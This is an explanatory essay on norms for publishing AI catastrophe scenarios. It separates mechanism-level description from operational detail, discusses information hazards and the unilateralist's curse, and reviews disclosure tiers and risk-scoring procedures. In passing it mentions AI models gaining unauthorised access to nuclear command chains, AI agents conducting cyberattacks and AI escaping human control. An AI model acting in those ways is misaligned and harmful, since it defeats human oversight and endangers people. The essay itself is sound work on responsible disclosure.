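# Safety rules for publishing catastrophe scenarios without giving instructions or predicting who will be responsible

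## What the two rules say and whom they concern

People who warn the public about disasters that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause tend to follow two safety rules. They explain how the harm could come about without telling anyone how to cause it, and they do not predict which company or country will be to blame. The difference between explaining and instructing is easiest to see in two sentences about one imagined blackout:

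> The power company had let a single AI system run both the grid and the backup controls, so when that system failed, nobody could restart the grid for three weeks.

> To keep the grid down for three weeks, get [item], use it on [component] at [time], and if [problem] comes up, switch to [alternative].

An engineer who reads the explanation can act on it by separating the backup controls from the AI system. The brackets in the instruction stand for details that an attacker would otherwise have to discover alone, probably after some failures. Filling them in would not help most readers understand why the blackout lasted so long, though the people who maintain that component might well want to know.

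The blackout story is a small *catastrophe scenario*, a description of events that end in mass casualties or comparable harm. Its author presents it as possible but need not expect it to happen. Authors differ on what the ending has to be. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for the news site Axios, noted that some people use AI "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

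A *mechanism-level description* explains what causes what in a scenario, in enough detail for readers to understand and reduce the risk but not enough for anyone to carry out the harm. *Operational detail* is information that helps someone choose, obtain, make, sequence, troubleshoot, deliver or conceal a means of harm. Length and technical vocabulary are poor indicators of operational detail, which may be a single number and may be absent from ten pages on why a safeguard failed.

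Warnings about nuclear war give a real example of the mechanism level. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an explainer by the Associated Press, describes a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The RAND researchers concluded that AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if states put AI models into the decision-making chain, or if models gained unauthorised access to it. Legislators can act on this finding by keeping models out of the chain, and it does not explain how to gain access.

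### Information that can do harm

The theory behind the rule on detail starts from the idea of an *information hazard*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that causes harm or enables someone to cause it. An imagined future is neither true nor false when its author writes it, so the hazard comes from the facts about the present that the author usually draws on, such as which systems depend on which others and where the safeguards are weak.

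Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a plain-language guide to Bostrom's terms, explains that in the cases that worry people most, the harm falls on people other than the one who learns the information, though the term is often misread as covering only harm to that person. The guide also stresses that a hazard is a risk, which may never lead to harm, and advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology. It suggests "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm.

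The government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, describing information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share". This treats the information itself as the hazard. Bostrom's definition, which treats the risk as the hazard, seems more useful for a writer because the same paragraph can be dangerous for one audience and harmless for another. The danger depends largely on *uplift*, which is how much a source of information increases a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with what they could do without it.

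Bostrom thought that facts already in print can still do further damage. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to choose from, most of them poor, and a writer who points out the most promising ones shortens the search. Bostrom called this an *attention hazard*, an information hazard that works by directing people to a danger they had overlooked, even when every fact about it is public.

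A mechanism-level description contains no operational detail, but it can still create an attention hazard by showing a hostile reader where to look. Bostrom also observed that a general idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The rule on detail therefore lowers the risk without removing it, and it probably helps most against readers who lack the skill to work out the missing details.

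### Record, blame and prediction

The rule against predicting a culprit concerns *named actors*, meaning real, identifiable companies, countries, groups or people. It does not ban all naming, though readers sometimes think it does. Three kinds of statement can name a company in connection with a disaster, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of statement | Example, with an invented Company X | What would support it |
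|---|---|---|
| Record of what a system did | "An agent built by Company X entered a hospital's network on 3 March." | Logs, the company's own disclosure, an outside investigation |
| Blame for a past event | "Company X is responsible for the hospital's outage, because its managers skipped the test that would have caught the fault." | The record, with evidence about causes and about the company's duties |
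| Prediction about a future event | "Company X will cause the first mass-casualty AI disaster." | Grounds for expecting the disaster, and for expecting this company to cause it rather than any other |

*Responsibility attribution* is the general term for a statement that a particular actor caused an event or will cause one. The rule excludes only predictions. A writer who follows the rule can still publish a record of an incident or argue that a company deserves the blame for one.

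Careful publications name companies freely in this way. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, each released a model in 2025 with added precautions against misuse for weapons. Anthropic, for instance, could not rule out that further testing would show that its model had crossed the company's own danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues make this pointed statement about Anthropic without predicting that it will be responsible for a catastrophe.

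A company's record helps predict whether it will be responsible for a catastrophe, but less than it seems to, because companies differ in how much they disclose. One that reports every incident will look more dangerous than a rival that reports none, so a reader who relies only on the public record may pick the wrong company.

A prediction also makes claims it doesn't state. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September 2026, said that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist and science communicator Davila Montenegro pointed out that this sentence is conditional and objected to people repeating it as a date. A forecast needs a clearly defined event, and evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack does not establish how likely extinction is. A date adds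 the claims that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that someone will deploy them, and that they will defeat the safeguards in time. Each of these claims needs its own argument. Because the uncertainties may be linked, multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead.

Davila Montenegro's reasoning about dates also applies to names. "Company X will cause it" predicts both that a catastrophe will happen and which of several similar developers will cause it first, and even the forecast without the name is uncertain. Scribner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, as saying that anyone who gives such figures is "just making a wild guess".

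### Who publishes catastrophe scenarios

Researchers, advocacy groups, AI companies, governments, journalists and novelists all publish this material, and they want different things from it.

Researchers want to publish enough detail for other specialists to test their claims, but the law can discourage this. According to Bengio and colleagues, anyone who studies how far AI helps with weapons development, or who publishes the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often measure how much an AI system helps with similar but harmless laboratory work. Some evaluators withhold their results entirely. Readers outside the field then have to take much on trust, and evidence about the size of the risk remains limited.

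Governments publish warnings to inform decisions, and they have diplomatic reasons to be careful about whom they name. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated its advisers. Its writers had full discretion over the content, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. To be concrete, the 2026 edition draws on scenarios and forecasts from new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. Governments may also know more than they publish, because they keep much of the relevant data classified, particularly data on how states use AI.

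Advocacy groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, want readers to act. A correct scenario that doesn't move readers is of little use to these groups, so they have a reason to write vividly and pick an opponent.

The motives of AI companies are the most disputed, because a company that describes the danger of its product is also describing its power. Serazio (2026) made that case in a Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the worst-case arguments were "sci-fi" and helped the companies recruit. The suspicion is reasonable, but a warning can serve its author and still be right, and Davila Montenegro allows that people inside the laboratories may see weaknesses in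 the systems. Company disclosures can also be both self-serving and informative. When Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a pathogen more dangerous, it gave evidence of a threat and also advertised its safeguards.

Journalists have to explain these scenarios to people with a few minutes to spare. Scribner's explainer describes two broad paths, in which people use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. It stays at the level of mechanism throughout. Not every journalist is satisfied with that level of detail. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a column for the Chicago Sun-Times, Steinberg asked Google's chatbot Gemini that question and got four categories of risk. One involved an AI that "neutralizes" whatever stands in its way, to which Steinberg responded, "Again, how?"

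Novelists have the most freedom. They don't have to forecast anything, and they can make a plot convincing through its characters and consequences, without a method that would work. They can also blame the disaster on a *composite actor*, an invented company or state that stands for several real ones. Some writers of non-fiction scenarios do this too.

### No single code

No single code of conduct binds all these publishers. The two rules exist as informal practice and in scattered documents that each cover part of them.

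Ofcom's *Section three* (2024), the crime section of the British communications regulator's Broadcasting Code, contains one of the closest written equivalents to the rule on detail. Its rule 3.4 forbids broadcasters to air descriptions or demonstrations of criminal techniques with "essential details which could enable the commission of crime", wording close to the definition of operational detail. The code covers only television, radio and the BBC's on-demand programmes, so a publisher could still print such details in a book. Rule 3.4 is also limited to criminal techniques, and a scenario in which an AI system escapes control by accident may involve none. It makes an exception for material that is "editorially justified", so editors are the first to make that difficult judgement. The section does not cover predictions about who will cause a future disaster.

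*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for AI research, with a procedure for judging information hazards and four levels of disclosure. The levels are a form of *tiered disclosure*, in which audiences such as the public, vetted experts and internal staff get different amounts of detail. Navaie intends the code for journals, conferences, funders and laboratories, and only for research claims about safety, so it would not cover a columnist or a campaign group. Navaie expects adoption to be difficult because whoever takes on the obligations first bears burdens that competitors avoid.

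A small finding in the same paper is a reason not to withhold detail too readily. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping a system's goals acceptable to people, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers with a single coder is very little evidence, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8 per cent. Still, when outside checking is this rare, withholding methods makes it harder for such checking to start.

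### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

For years, AI catastrophe was a subject for specialists. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writes that earlier warnings stayed within their own community and faded. In Lambert's account, a run of AI incidents and scientific results had made the public more receptive by September 2026, and Coxon's resignation then spread the alarm. Lambert says that some of the most extreme views reached the public, those that give mass extinction a moderate probability. Scribner, writing the day before Lambert, also saw the warnings "breaking into the mainstream". Several AI executives endorsed slowing development that month, which gave the scenarios political weight.

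Polls from the autumn show how large the audience had become. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys, because question wording can shift answers. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

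An audience of that size wants specifics. The column describes a neighbour of Steinberg's who had begun storing freeze-dried food, apparently with no clear idea of what it was for. Coxon conceded that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and promised to work on it. A clear explanation can do more good when it reaches more readers, but it is also more likely to reach someone who means harm. Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity, and operational detail most directly increases the danger of misuse by people. The same poll found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards for AI companies, which would be hard to enforce if nobody could publish what a named company's systems had done.

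## When true information does harm, and who should decide

Safety inspectors and attackers both need to know how an AI system can fail. The rule on detail assumes that a writer can help the inspectors more than the attackers. Whether that is true depends on what kind of information the writer publishes, who reads it and what those readers could already do.

### Five kinds of information hazard

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Five of these forms matter for catastrophe scenarios, and a locked biscuit tin in a house full of children can illustrate all five.

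| Hazard | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific facts | The code for the lock |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | "You could unscrew the hinges." |
| Attention | A pointer to something people could already see or look up | "Nobody is to touch the tin behind the flour!" |
| Template | A person or practice that others copy | An older sister who raids the tin and never gets caught |
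| Signalling | What a statement reveals about whoever makes it | A child who reports the loose hinges looks like a thief, so the next child to notice keeps quiet |

Leaving out the code removes the data hazard, which is mainly what the rule on detail does. Ideas are harder to handle, because a child who has heard that the hinges can be unscrewed can find a screwdriver without help. Bostrom added that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to repeat it.

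A scenario with a competent and admired villain could create a template hazard, since readers may copy the villain's conduct without using any particular fact. Bostrom also listed an evocation hazard, in which a vivid account triggers mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not. Signalling hazards discourage people from giving warnings at all. Bostrom feared that able researchers would protect their reputations by avoiding subjects that attract cranks, leaving important questions unstudied.

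An April 1999 message about biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, is unusually direct evidence for attention hazards. Pita and Gunaratna reproduce it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The facts were already published in books and journals, and the warnings gave the group a reason to read them.

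One message is not enough to establish what caused the programme, and George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to another group's attack in 1995. The message is still a reason not to tell readers how easy a catastrophe would be to cause. That claim makes a warning more dramatic but does little to help defenders. Even a ban can draw attention to a weapon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that Japan inferred from the international agreement against biological weapons that Western powers thought them useful, and started its own programme.

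### Who could use it, and who already has it

The danger of a piece of information depends partly on its audience, so Lewis and colleagues want authors to consider who could misuse it, how easily those people would find it anyway, and who needs it for defence.

Many people who might misuse information lack the money, time or equipment to do so. They may also lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill learned by doing and seldom written down. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, printed detail should matter little. Al-Qaeda's programme partly supports this argument, because the group failed to recruit the specialists and obtain the materials it needed before the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan forced it to abandon its laboratory.

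Text can replace some skill, however. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can substitute for scarce resources, and that the hardest piece of information to find is the most dangerous to publish. That piece may be a technique. AI models probably make lack of skill even less of a barrier. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concluded that a general-purpose model can supply expertise whose absence used to hold novices back, although the tasks were done on computers and did not test laboratory skill. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops most attackers, troubleshooting advice is among the worst things a writer could publish.

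Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the greatest danger comes from people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply published knowledge but not to discover it alone. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new scientific insight mainly helps highly skilled people, while ready-made code helps people who could not have written it.

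A writer who has published something risky can usually say that it was already public. This is a good defence when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they will have found the information themselves. It is much weaker when there are many unsophisticated attackers. Lewis and colleagues note that many of these people may never reach even an easily rediscovered insight on their own.

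"Public" can also mean anything from a front page to a footnote in a specialist journal. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Esvelt (2018) discussed a disputed piece of virus research that specialists had long known to be feasible. Most people had not realized this until news articles spelled it out. Esvelt added that dangerous technical details were available online, and deliberately gave no references for that paragraph. Each citation of such material seems nearly harmless, but together the citations make it easy for anyone to find, which Esvelt called a tragedy of the commons.

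Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could use that excuse, so they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That seems a good habit, though it requires authors to ignore the occasional case where another group is about to publish and withholding their own paper would protect almost nobody.

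### Whether defenders need it more

Defenders sometimes need information more than attackers do, and the best examples come from computer security. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, by the legal scholar Swire (2004), starts from the experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise Swire's answer, open-source code tends to favour defenders because flaws are hard to hide and programmers fix the ones they learn about. By contrast, an army that publishes a map of its minefields has little to learn from outsiders.

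Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the lesson from software carries over to AI. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But when a researcher described a weakness in mechanical master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are just as hard to replace, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. A scenario about such a habit may alert people to a problem they cannot fix.

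Researchers who say their work helps defenders do not always offer countermeasures. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found concrete countermeasures in only 8. It counted reporting a flaw, restricting access and giving defenders advice specific to language models as concrete. Including generic advice raised the total to 17. Defenders can devise their own countermeasures from a paper that offers none, but the low count makes it hard to assume that publication mainly helps them.

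*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate AI search results, shows one way to help defenders without publishing everything. The paper includes its measurements, arguing that manipulation was already a business and that defenders needed the measurements more than manipulators, who could buy the know-how. Neither argument required releasing a working tool, and the paper withholds the templates for generating the content.

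### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how attention, skill and defence combine:

> expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before anyone publishes anything, there is an average of one attempt every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and a successful attempt kills 10,000 people.

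| What is in print | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 5% | 10 |
| A mechanism-level article | 0.022 | 4% | 8.8 |
| The same article with instructions | 0.022 | 8% | 17.6 |

The article draws attention to the danger, so attempts rise by 10 per cent. It also prompts defenders to repair a safeguard, which cuts each attempt's chance of success to 4 per cent. Overall, expected deaths fall by 12 per cent. Adding instructions to the article raises the chance of success to 8 per cent despite the repair, making expected deaths twice as high as with the article alone.

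The article's benefit depends entirely on whether the defenders act and how quickly. If they ignore it, the chance of success stays at 5 per cent and expected deaths rise to 11 a year. If they act but need two years for the repair, the article adds two expected deaths during that time and prevents 1.2 a year afterwards, so the deaths prevented equal the deaths added only about three years and eight months after publication. Publishing after the repair avoids the added deaths, which is one reason people who find software flaws usually tell the manufacturer first.

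Nobody can measure the number of attempts with any confidence, because attempts are rare and the people who make them hide them. Nobody can count the attempts that one article caused either, because that would require knowing who would have tried without it. Damage is also largely a guess, since the worst events have few or no precedents. But the damage estimate is the same in all three rows, so a writer who is only comparing drafts can ignore it.

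Experiments come closest to measuring the chance that an attack would succeed. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet access alone. But these studies use harmless substitute tasks, and a successful attack requires more than success at such a task.

Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. The invented figures follow that pattern, with 1.2 extra expected deaths a year from wrongly suppressing the article and 8.8 from wrongly adding the instructions. The balance could be different if defenders benefited more or the instructions had less effect. The model also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public control over research, which Shevlane and Dafoe say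 a real decision has to include.

### Secrecy and the unilateralist's curse

Some experts think that secrecy will fail whatever any one author decides. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), writing about the virus research that Esvelt discussed, argued that the experiment only demonstrated a capability that scientists already assumed existed. They argued that no policy could remove that capability, so they preferred measures that make misuse more difficult and easier to detect.

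Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that when people argue loudly about whether something should have been published, hostile readers learn which methods the experts fear.

These arguments work better against late or clumsy secrecy than against quietly leaving something out. An omission that only delays an attacker can still give defenders time to act. It also keeps the choice open, because an author can add a detail later but cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI systems that can generate knowledge rapidly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible, and suggests monitored access for trusted institutions as a compromise.

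Withholding information has drawbacks even when it succeeds. In a guide to information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that people use the term "information hazard" to shut down discussion of already available material, and then cannot explain why without creating another hazard. In one of their hypothetical cases, an academic keeps quiet about how often a bacterium escapes from laboratories, and researchers elsewhere start working on it with lax containment.

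Quiet omission also has to survive everyone else's judgement. Suppose that ten authors independently write up the same dangerous instructions, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the text safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 65 per cent. In general, for *N* authors who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake:

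> chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With twenty authors, it reaches 88 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this effect the *unilateralist's curse*. It can occur even when nobody is selfish or careless and each author is right nine times out of ten, because the most optimistic author decides for the group. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

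Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 65 per cent figure is correct only if the ten authors make their mistakes independently. Real authors read the same sources and talk to one another, so their errors overlap. If they were always right or wrong together, the chance of publication would be only 10 per cent. For a real group, the chance is probably between the two figures.

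### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting.

The most obvious way to do this is for authors to compare their evidence before anyone publishes, which may show who has made the mistake. But discussion takes time, and authors may not know about each other or may still disagree at the end. When the information itself is hazardous, circulating a draft for discussion already discloses it.

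An author who cannot consult anyone can still correct for the curse by imagining that everyone else with the same information has decided against publishing, and asking whether publishing still seems right. A careful bidder makes a similar correction by offering less than the item seems to be worth. In one worked example, Bostrom and colleagues calculated how good an action should look before anyone takes it. The threshold was 0.54 standard deviations of people's errors for two people, and 1 standard deviation for four. They concede that the full calculation is usually impractical, because people have limited powers of calculation and can seldom express the value of an action as a single number. Even a rough version should make an author more careful.

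Authors can also keep their own opinions but let a group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". In theory, a majority vote is very effective. If the ten authors vote and their errors are independent, the chance that at least six wrongly approve the text is about 1 in 7,000.

It is less clear who should vote. People who already have dangerous material may be unusually keen on it, since more cautious people stopped before they acquired it. People whom a disaster would harm may have no vote. Laws can replace a vote, but national laws only move the problem to the country with the most permissive rules. A group decision also fails if one person ignores it. Crawford and colleagues describe how a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand in 1997 after officials refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believed that farmers had smuggled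 it in.

The principle of conformity could also have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American failure in Vietnam, since most colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed publication. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that people may remember unilateral acts that went well better than those that went badly, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured the leak.

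*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and that anyone who wants information withheld should have to identify a specific harm. Commenters added that the curse depends on everyone pursuing the common good. So if employees of an AI company, to protect the company, stay quiet about a failure, their silence is no evidence that publishing the facts would be dangerous.

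In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) narrows the cases that need the principle of conformity. A researcher who finds a promising but doubtful drug molecule can usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare extreme disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. Armstrong thought that future AI combined all three. On this reasoning, conformity makes much more sense for instructions that could enable mass harm than for a record of a company's misconduct.

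Insiders alone should not run the group that decides. Bostrom noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's view that many insiders owe their power mainly to their access to secrets. Researchers have the opposite bias, toward publishing, because they tend to overrate the importance of their own field. Navaie would have the lead researcher, an unaffiliated safety reviewer and an external expert decide together and sign a public log.

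How such a panel decides matters as much as who sits on it. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block something useful. If three independent reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe text dangerous, giving each a veto would block it 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent under a majority vote.

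Esvelt wanted experts to give this advice before an experiment begins, although scientists often hide their plans for fear that a rival will publish first. He thought early reviewers of the disputed virus research could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits. Writers of catastrophe scenarios can get early advice more easily by showing a specialist the outline, so that the specialist can suggest a different example before anyone has written the dangerous one.

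## Written rules for what to publish, with a worked example

A specialist who reads an outline needs a standard for deciding what to cut. Several organisations have written such standards since 2024, mostly for biology, so a writer with a scenario about a bank or a power station has to adapt them.

### Sorting information by audience

The simplest rules are in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI. It covers tests of whether AI models could help people misuse biology and divides the information from those tests into three tiers.

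| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, the kind of people who took part, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, techniques for boosting a model's performance in a test |
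| Private | The people responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private data sets |

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm and how. A fully detailed one is close to a complete catastrophe scenario, and the Frontier Model Forum would share it only with trusted contacts. If the possible harm is very large, the Forum would withhold most of the threat model even from them.

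The public still gets some of the evidence. For example, developers who test a model with a set of questions should publish one of the questions, after blanking out anything hazardous in it.

The tier for some information depends on the results. The Forum normally wants developers to name the models they tested, but not if the results show a weakness that could greatly increase the danger. In that case, only the people who can act on the weakness should hear about it until someone has repaired it or a fixed period, such as 12 months, has passed.

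Some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. When a model has the ability, the brief allows researchers to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each approach is reasonable, but together they let a company be most open when it has good news. An experienced reader might also guess the result from how little the report contains.

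Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to boost a model's performance during a test. The Forum found too little agreement on this, so it put the techniques in the trusted tier and suggested that developers publish only general principles or the number of hours they spent.

Navaie's code has four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with the dangerous parts removed, give the sensitive material to vetted outsiders, or delay its release. Vetted access already exists in at least one case, since researchers have to apply for the sensitive data from a 2025 study of DNA-order screening. Navaie compares the code to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. Outsiders can then judge whether a drug is safe without learning how to make it.

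Drugs are an easy case because the recipe and the evidence of safety are mostly in separate documents, whereas in a catastrophe scenario they are often in the same sentence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to separate the two in risk models, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely each step is. Participants supported sharing the general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to other people than its numbers, which are more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere.

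Scenario writers can borrow this idea. They can often publish structure, such as "damage to the main system spreads to the backup", and leave out numbers, such as the skill an attacker would need or the share of attempts that the safeguards miss. But workshop participants also wanted to reserve some structural components for trusted bodies, so structure is not always safe to publish. Writers also can't remove everything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down risk analysis that was too general to trace a path to harm.

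### Scoring the danger

Once someone has judged how dangerous a piece of information is, a writer can use tiers to decide where it should go. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out a procedure for making that judgement. They wrote it for the Meselson Center, the part of RAND that studies biological threats, and tried it out on existing RAND projects.

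Researchers at the centre would fill in two forms with 26 questions in total. The first form has ten questions, usually takes less than half an hour and is submitted with the research proposal. Researchers first say whether the project might reveal a new kind of information hazard, create a new example of a known kind or amplify an existing one. Those who answer "no" can skip the questions about the nature of the harm. The others describe the worrying information, who could exploit it and how bad the result might be. The form also covers benefits, including those unrelated to security that would be lost if the centre cancelled the project.

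The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Researchers complete it within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint, because they may not recognise a hazard until the work is under way. They repeat both forms at the end, before publication.

Some of the answers are scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how serious its consequences would be. The centre combines these scores in a grid to place the project in one of four groups.

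| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous parts such as the methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In one example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences. That puts it in the intermediate group, so the centre would publish the results and leave out the methods.

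The grid works least well for rare disasters, which are the usual subject of catastrophe scenarios. Atanda and colleagues point out that it can give the same likelihood score to chances of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly for events that are very unlikely and very serious. This is sensible, but it requires an estimate of the probability.

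A score also depends on who fills in the form. Researchers who miss a hazard will answer "no" to the opening question, and their managers may have no reason to disagree. Repeating the forms at the end gives the centre a second chance to notice the hazard, but the same researchers fill them in.

### Describing a threat without its workings

Newcomers to a subject are poorly placed to score anything. For them, *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) recommends habits that usually make scoring unnecessary. This version of the guidance is for students on an introductory course about pandemics.

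Their main advice is to avoid inventing new ways to hurt people. Students should use well-known historical examples and concentrate on defences that work against many threats. If they need an imaginary threat, they can treat it as a "black box" and describe only its effects. For example, a group can discuss how hospitals would cope with an invented disease that spreads quickly and resists every vaccine, without speculating about the biology behind those traits.

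The black box works well for catastrophe scenarios because most of the drama and many of the lessons are in the effects. It works less well when the lesson is about the cause, because a reader who learns only that "the AI system failed" cannot tell whether the remedy is a better backup, a stricter test or a different supplier.

Bakerlee and Alexanian also distinguish between a general weakness and a list of the places that have it. They would let students discuss that some companies skip an important safety check, but they think a list of those companies would be an information hazard. A company's name can therefore be operational detail if an attacker could use it to find a target. Journalists, however, may want to name the same companies to hold them to account. One option is to name a company after it has fixed the problem.

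To show how much risk early disclosure might add, Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of the total risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody publishes the design, others will rediscover it in ten years, which leaves 20 years of danger. If someone publishes it today, the danger lasts 30 years, which is 50 per cent longer. This adds half of 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent of the original total risk.

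Bakerlee and Alexanian overstate this as an increase of 2.5 percentage points. If the total risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent, it would rise to 10.25 per cent, not 12.5. That is still a large increase for one idea to cause. The calculation leaves out any defences that people might build because of the early warning, but Bakerlee and Alexanian think those benefits will often be small, because weaknesses in biology are usually hard to repair.

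Governments use a version of the black box too. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It covers 95 risks, counting linked scenarios. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the internal assessment is classified, and some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

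In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government calls its approach "transparent by default" but says it does not publish some highly sensitive areas. It plans for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Because nobody can predict exactly how a risk will unfold, the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

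An earlier edition included a scenario titled *Malicious attack*, in which a "hostile state or criminal actor" attacks a single institution that the financial system depends on. The institution's systems are unavailable for at least a week and only partly working for a few more weeks, and people may lose confidence in the country's financial data. The scenario names neither the attacker nor the institution, but a bank can still use it to check whether it could survive a week without the service. The UK government has told readers that its worst-case scenarios are not predictions.

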